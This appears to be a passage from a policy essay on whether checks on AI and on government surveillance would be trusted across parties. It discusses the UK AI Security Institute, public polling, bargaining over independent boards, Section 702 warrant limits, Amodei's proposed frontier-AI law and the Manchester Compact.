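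Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate to an insulated agency only when they can set it a clear goal, public preferences are fairly settled, and the agency won't have to make major choices about values or about who gains and loses. Measuring whether an AI model can help someone attack a power grid fits these conditions fairly well, but deciding how much of that risk to accept in return for faster medical research does not, so elected politicians should probably keep that decision.

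### Why the UK institute survived

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour won the general election the following July and kept the institute. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The US renamed its own institute less than four months later.

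Low party conflict explains the institute's survival better than legal insulation does. Labour did not object to the institute's purpose, and its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, which went further than the Conservatives had. The institute had no legal insulation, because it is part of a government department, with no law of its own, no seats for the opposition and no protection for its director. A minister could have closed it without a vote in Parliament.

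That made the change of government an easy test, because a party that wants more AI oversight has little reason to close an AI testing body. The test would be harder if the next government wanted less oversight, as Trump's did in 2025. Even then, the American institute survived with a new name and a narrower mission.

The institute's design may also have helped. It tests models and publishes research but can't fine a company or block a release, so few people have a strong reason to want it gone. It also examines companies more than it examines the government. The privacy board had far more legal structure but still lost its quorum within days of Trump's return to office, perhaps because its job was to find fault with the government's own surveillance.

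These few cases don't support a firm rule. In the same weeks, Trump also disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board, an advisory body that was investigating a hack of telecommunications companies (Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*), even though it had no power to punish anyone.

### Whom the public would trust

Polls suggest that independent experts have support from both parties. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports a survey of 2,036 people conducted from 28 August to 4 September 2025. In the survey, 56% trusted independent subject matter experts to make sure that AI has proper guardrails. The share was 59% among Democrats, 56% among Republicans and 48% among political independents. Trust in federal agencies was lower, at 40% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans.

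If Fathom interviewed about 700 people from each party, the margin of error on a gap between the parties is about 5 points. The 3-point gap on experts could be chance, but the 10-point gap on federal agencies probably isn't. Republicans trusted the agencies more than Democrats did while their own party ran them, which fits a control effect, but the survey has no figures by party from Biden's presidency to confirm it.

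*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters that December, in which no single overseer had the support of three in ten voters. Fathom let people say they trusted several groups, while Fox made them choose one, so the two polls' results need not conflict.

| Possible overseer | Trust it to ensure guardrails (Fathom) | Should oversee AI (Fox News) |
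|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 56% | not among the reported answers |
| Technology companies | 50% | 28% |
| State agencies or governments | 44% | 26% |
| Federal agencies | 42% | not among the reported answers |
| Elected officials in Washington (Fathom) or Congress (Fox News) | 35% | 24% |
| The president | not among the reported answers | 11% |

The options that appear on both lists rank in the same order. Fox's answers, together with the roughly one in ten voters who wanted no regulation, add up to about 99%, so an expert board was not among the options. Some voters who chose the technology industry may have wanted expertise and might have preferred a board if Fox had offered one.

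Fathom promotes independent organisations that would verify AI systems, and its question described them favourably. It said the experts would include "those from groups representing the public interest", which few people would object to, and it didn't mention who would appoint them. A Democrat and a Republican could each picture experts they would have chosen themselves, and both might change their minds on learning that Trump or a Democratic president had appointed them. The 56% is better evidence that people like the idea of independence than that they would trust a particular board.

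### Agreeing before the next election

Support for the checks themselves can depend on who is in power. In *Does Public Support for Judicial Power Depend on Who Is in Political Power?* (2020), the political scientists Brandon Bartels and Eric Kramon used survey data from 34 African countries and found that people who identified with the president's party were less supportive of the courts' power to constrain the president than other people were. An AI board is not a court, and party politics in many of these countries differs from that in the United States. But Americans' views of press reports on secret anti-terrorism methods showed a similar pattern under Bush and Obama.

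This is a serious problem for any independent board, because it needs defenders most when a president attacks it, and that is when his supporters, perhaps half the country, have the least interest in defending it. Politicians show the same tendency. In September 2025 Ron Wyden led members of Congress in asking the appeals court to uphold the privacy board's independence. All those named in his office's press release (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025) were Democrats, who were then out of power. Wyden had also challenged the Obama administration over surveillance, so he is harder to accuse of inconsistency.

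A party's interest in a board depends on how likely it is to win the next election. Suppose it puts that chance at p. The board would cost it g in lost freedom if it won and save it l, by restraining its opponents, if it lost. It should support the board when

(1 − p) × l > p × g

With l = 10 and g = 5, this holds whenever p is below two-thirds. If the other party has the same l and g, it will agree when its own chance of winning is below two-thirds. A deal is possible as long as each party thinks it has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of winning. Once the result is known, p is 1 for the winner, so it has nothing to gain from the board until it starts to worry about the next election.

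Tom Ginsburg makes a similar argument about courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), treating a strong constitutional court as insurance for politicians who may soon be in opposition. The deal depends on each party fearing its opponents' use of power more than it values its own freedom to use it. If the two were equal, there would be no odds of holding power at which both parties gained. Exaggerated fear of the other side makes people distrust a surveillance programme or an AI regulator, but it could also make their parties more willing to agree on a board.

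The United States may have such an opportunity in 2027 and 2028. Democrats will control Congress and Trump the presidency, so neither party can easily pass a law alone, and Trump can't run again in 2028. Congress could create an AI board now and have it begin work on 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office, so neither party would know whose president it was restraining. The delay would be harmful if dangerous models arrived before then, and the parties would have less reason to agree if one of them became a clear favourite to win the presidency before the law passed.

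The agreement would also have to last if the winning party changed its mind. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his own, whereas repealing a law takes a vote of both chambers of Congress. But the privacy board lost its quorum even though its law remained in force, and after *Slaughter* the next president could probably dismiss the members of any AI board that gave orders to companies. The parties would do better to bargain over rules that a president can't undo alone. These rules could require votes from both parties for major decisions, let the remaining members keep publishing findings when seats are empty, and place the testers in an office that works for Congress.

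## Limits and disclosure that apply under any government

Legislators can insulate a regulator, which changes who makes its decisions. They can also restrict what officials may do with AI, whoever holds office, so that voters have less to fear from a government they distrust.

The Democrat in the earlier example values an AI surveillance programme at 10 and the harm from misuse at 100. She puts the probability of misuse at 5% under a Democratic president and 20% under a Republican, so she supports the programme only under her own party. If Congress adds legal limits that prevent three-quarters of the misuse, the probabilities fall to 1.25% and 5%, and the expected harm falls to 1.25 and 5. Both are below the programme's value of 10, so she accepts it under either party, although she still thinks misuse is four times as likely under a Republican.

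The example assumes that the limits don't reduce the programme's benefit. If they slowed the programme so much that its benefit fell below 5, she would again oppose it under a Republican. It also assumes that the limits work equally well under both presidents, but a president who wants to abuse a programme will try hardest to get round them. If they prevented only a quarter of the misuse under a Republican, the probability would be 15% and her position would still change with the president's party. Most importantly, the limits must prevent more than half of the misuse by the president she distrusts.

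Limits could even make some people start changing sides depending on which party is in power. Someone who puts the harm at 300 opposes the original programme under both parties. With the limits, she expects a harm of 3.75 under her own party and 15 under the other, so she supports the programme only under her own. The limits shift the range of harm estimates at which people change sides from 50–200 to 200–800. The control effect shrinks only if fewer people are in the higher range. That seems likely for routine surveillance, but less likely for a system that people think could help a president stay in power illegally.

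### Who enforces the limits

In the table, a hostile government is one that wants to do what the limit forbids.

| Limit | Who enforces it | How a hostile government could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A law instead of an executive order | Courts, and Congress through its control of budgets | Not enforcing it, or interpreting it narrowly |
| Warrant requirement | A judge, before the search | Searching without asking, or buying the same data |
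| Ban on a named use | Courts, usually after somebody sues | Calling the use something else |
| Published logs and test results | Journalists, researchers and legislators | Leaving results out, or classifying them |
| Access for minority-party legislators | The legislators themselves | Refusing or delaying their requests |
| Court review | Judges | Withholding evidence, or keeping rulings secret |
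| Expiry date | Congress, by refusing to renew the power | Continuing under old approvals, or tying renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass |

A law is harder to undo than Biden's AI order was, because repeal usually takes 60 of the 100 Senate votes and a House majority. But officials can also ignore a law. From 2018 to 2024, the FBI needed a warrant for a small category of Section 702 searches in certain criminal investigations. It carried out dozens of these searches and never got a warrant, according to an explainer by Hannah James and Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, which Senator Dick Durbin entered in the Congressional Record (2026). The change of president from Trump to Biden during those years did not fix the problem.

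Durbin, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, have proposed a much broader rule in the SAFE Act, a bill that would require officials to get a warrant to read any American's messages in the Section 702 data, except in cases such as emergencies. Under the current proposals, officials could first check whether the data included anything about a person and would need a judge's approval only to read it, which would limit delays. Congress could also require software that prevents officials from opening a message until a court has approved it, which would make the new rule harder to ignore than the old one.

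Goitein argues in the Brennan Center's *Beyond Pulte, Congress Cannot Renew Spy Law Without Reforms* (2026) that "no government official should be entrusted with warrantless access" to Americans' communications. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, but past abuses support the argument. FBI agents have improperly searched for the communications of members of Congress, more than 19,000 campaign donors, and protesters from across the political spectrum, so supporters of either party can imagine themselves as targets. The House has passed a warrant requirement twice, and Goitein cites a poll in which 76% of Americans supported one.

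A ban on a named use depends on how legislators define it. Durbin said the Department of Homeland Security had reportedly tracked protesters in real time with data bought from private brokers, under the pretext that they were "domestic terrorists". A ban on tracking protesters would not stop officials who claim to be tracking terrorists. Congress could instead ban something an outsider can observe, such as running the faces in a crowd through a database without a warrant. The SAFE Act would end warrantless purchases of Americans' data, so that officials could not buy what a judge had refused to let them collect.

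Published figures can mislead if their compilers leave things out. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers discovered that the FBI was using a search tool that bypassed the rules for approving and recording searches. The FBI did not count these searches, so its figures for 2024 and 2025 are too low by an unknown amount. The steep fall in reported searches after 2022 is therefore unreliable, and so is the privacy board staff's warning that the FBI was searching too rarely.

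A government could also publish only the AI test results it likes. If testers had to announce each test before running it, everyone could see when a result was missing. They could publish the date and score without revealing the questions, which developers might otherwise use to train their models.

Minority-party legislators have the strongest motive to look for missing results. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, request information from a federal agency. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether members can sue when an agency refuses, but the case ended in 2023 without a ruling. An AI law could settle the question by giving the senior member from each party the same test results at the same time, and an explicit right to sue for them. The minority might leak secrets or exaggerate what it finds, but each party can expect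 to be in the minority eventually and to use the right itself.

Judges often depend on the government for evidence. The court that supervises Section 702 doesn't do its own audits, and neither does Congress. Both rely on the Justice Department and the agencies to report violations, and Trump's administration has closed the FBI office that audited compliance. Still, in March 2026 the court found problems with how agencies were searching the data. Durbin complained in April that the administration was appealing the ruling and refusing to release it. The court could check the government's claims better if it had its own auditors, and legislators could respond to its findings if the law set a deadline for publishing them.

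An expiry date makes Congress decide again whether to keep a law, possibly under a different president. In 2015 the law that the NSA had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk expired, and Congress replaced it with one that ended the practice. The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 had less effect, because collection can continue under the court's earlier approval. A company that refuses to cooperate faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to Goitein. Congress could prevent collection from continuing after a lapse by making the court's approvals end with the law.

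Expiry dates are useful for a government's powers but dangerous for the limits on them. If the rules that make AI companies disclose their test results expired in 2029, a president who opposed regulation could end them by vetoing their renewal. In a law on AI surveillance, Congress could avoid this problem by putting an expiry date on the power to conduct the surveillance and making the warrant requirement permanent.

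### Why the limits should come first

Karpa and Rochlitz describe a "ratchet effect" in surveillance, which Karpa explains in his article on their 2022 survey. Once a government has built a surveillance system, later governments can use it and may find it hard to dismantle. Officials can't reliably take back data they have already copied and shared. In countries that alternate between more and less authoritarian governments, such a system can help an authoritarian government intimidate protesters and make a return to democracy harder.

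Karpa's main American example is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants. ICE uses an app that draws on the health insurance records of 79 million people to help decide where to conduct raids. In 2025 Congress gave ICE $75 billion, which it can spend until September 2029 without reporting how. The next president will take office eight months before that deadline and will inherit any remaining money and databases.

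The numbers from the surveillance example show why this matters even to people who trust the current president. Suppose that the benefit and harm are for each year and that no one can dismantle the programme. Without limits, the Democrat gains 10 − 5 = 5 in each year under her own party and loses 20 − 10 = 10 in each year under the other. If her party governs for a fraction q of the time, building the programme is worthwhile only when

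5q > 10(1 − q)

Without the limits, she gains from the programme on average only if her party holds the presidency more than two-thirds of the time. If the parties govern equally often, she loses an average of 2.5 a year, so she should oppose the programme even when her own president proposes it. With the limits that prevent three-quarters of the misuse, she gains 8.75 a year under her own party and 5 under the other, so she should support it however often her party wins.

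Legislators also have the most influence before a system exists, because the government needs their votes to pay for it. Afterwards, limiting it would require the party in power to give up something it already uses. Karpa therefore favours categorical limits on data collection, since officials can't misuse data that nobody has collected. Such limits aren't always possible. The government needs health records to pay for treatment, for example, so the limit there would have to be on sharing them with police or immigration agents.

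The ratchet effect does not always hold. Congress shut down a large programme, the bulk collection of telephone records, in 2015, although it took two years of public argument. Karpa's examples from Trump's second term show how quickly officials can connect existing databases, but nobody can know whether a later government will disconnect them.

### Checks outside government

Independent evaluators who work inside AI companies would stay there after an election and could contradict a government test that had become politicised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. A voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September recommends similar steps across the industry.

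A company that invites evaluators can also dismiss them or choose ones it expects to be lenient. Other voluntary promises are no more binding. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a more advanced model, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei describes steps like this as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

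Companies can also refuse to let a government use their products for certain purposes, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. A refusal can apply equally to a president of either party. But it protects the public only if the company is willing to lose the contract and no competitor accepts the work.

The obvious objection is that nobody elected these companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Voters can remove a president who sets a bad limit on military AI, but not a chief executive who does. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has likewise argued that AI's future should be "shaped by elected governments serving the public".

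A defender of Anthropic could reply that refusing to sell something doesn't set a rule for the whole country. The government can buy from another company, build its own system, or ask Congress to change the law. This reply is strongest when there are many suppliers. If only three or four companies can build the most capable models and all of them refuse the same use, their contracts will restrict the government much as a law would, without any legislature having voted for the restriction.

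Anthropic's supporters may not believe that companies have a general right to refuse the government. If they would want a Democratic administration to force a conservative-owned AI company to help investigate tax evasion, they were probably defending Anthropic's particular limits rather than a company's right to set them. Company restrictions are easier to defend as a temporary measure until Congress decides what the government may do.

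David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, would leave more to the companies, which would make their own limits the main protection. In September he said developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

### Amodei's outline for AI legislation

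Amodei doesn't think voluntary limits are enough. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). His outline, published on 30 November 2026, would apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier of capability.

Frontier AI companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and every company would have to let evaluators work inside it. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models.

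The government could also stop a company from releasing a model, or from training it or using it internally, if the model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Supporters should ask whether they would accept each of these powers in their opponents' hands. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want to pass an AI bill once they control Congress. If they succeed in 2027, Trump's officials will be the first to use its powers. Republicans would have to accept that a Democratic president could have the same powers from January 2029.

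Disclosure requires the least trust in the party in power. A Democrat can use a company's report of a serious incident without trusting Trump, and a Republican could do the same under a Democratic president. Embedded evaluators also require fairly little trust, provided the government can't choose all of them. Licensed testers are riskier, because a president could have officials withdraw the licence of an organisation whose findings he disliked.

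The power to block training is much harder to accept. Democrats would be letting Trump's appointees decide whether Anthropic may train its next model, after a judge found that his administration had illegally retaliated against the company for its views. Republicans might fear that a Democratic appointee would use the same power to hold back the whole industry. Protection from dismissal would reassure neither party, since it would probably not survive *Trump v. Slaughter*.

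A clear administrative process would help if it forced officials to give their reasons, hear the company's reply and defend the decision in court. But a company could lose its lead while it waited for a ruling. Parekh reports Amodei's view that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A judge struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic about five months after Hegseth made it. A block on training would be acceptable under either party only if courts reviewed it within days or weeks.

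Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, doubts that any process can remove the contested judgments, because the science of assessing AI risk is still too weak. He still supports giving government the power because he thinks companies are even less likely to weigh the public's interests properly. That is a good reason to let a government decide, but it won't reassure a voter who thinks the current government will abuse that power.

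A waiting period leaves officials less to decide, and a law could apply the same minimum to every company. Officials would still have to judge which models are significantly more capable. The limit would be modest, since Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. But Amodei would also let an agency lengthen the wait "substantially", which would let a hostile government delay one company much longer than its competitors. Congress could set a maximum or require its own approval for longer waits.

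Two other parts of the outline would let states and individuals act without the president's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A state led by one party could then keep stricter rules under a president from the other. Courts can also hear lawsuits whichever party runs the regulator, and Amodei wants people to keep their right to sue AI companies for harm caused by carelessness, even when a company has complied with federal law.

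Sacks objects to the plan for a reason that doesn't depend on who is president. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry's leading companies shape for their own benefit. VandeHei and Allen report his view that large AI companies can absorb the rules' fixed costs, while businesses with many small custom models can't.

Limiting the rules to frontier companies answers much of this objection, as long as the law defines the frontier narrowly. But a smaller company that is catching up would still face the full costs just as it became a serious competitor. Narrow rules would also miss some dangers, since smaller models that people can download and modify may have few safeguards. Amodei supports stricter state laws and continued liability, which could both be expensive for Anthropic, and this is some evidence that he doesn't only want to protect the company. However,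 a rule can favour a large company even if its chief executive proposes it sincerely.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI the same day Amodei published his outline. In 2027 Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

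Conservative and Labour voters could easily accept all of this under either Burnham's Labour government or the Conservatives, mainly because the compact doesn't yet give anyone a power to abuse. The announcement doesn't include details on who would check that countries comply or what would happen if they didn't. Disagreement could begin once governments had to decide who counts as a bad actor, since some would include their own protesters.

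The guardrails also deal mostly with developers and hardly at all with governments' own use of AI. A voter who fears that her government will use facial recognition against its opponents would have no more protection than before. A later government could easily abandon such an agreement. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice under Democratic presidents and left it twice under Trump.

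International cooperation could still provide a check that survives an election. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, and an American president can't fire British testers. If the institute and its American counterpart tested the same model and both published their results, people could notice if one government hid a danger. But British ministers control the institute, so its reports would need the same protection from selective publication as American ones. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If these include specific tests and a duty to publish the results, voters will be able to judge whether they would trust the compact under a government they oppose.
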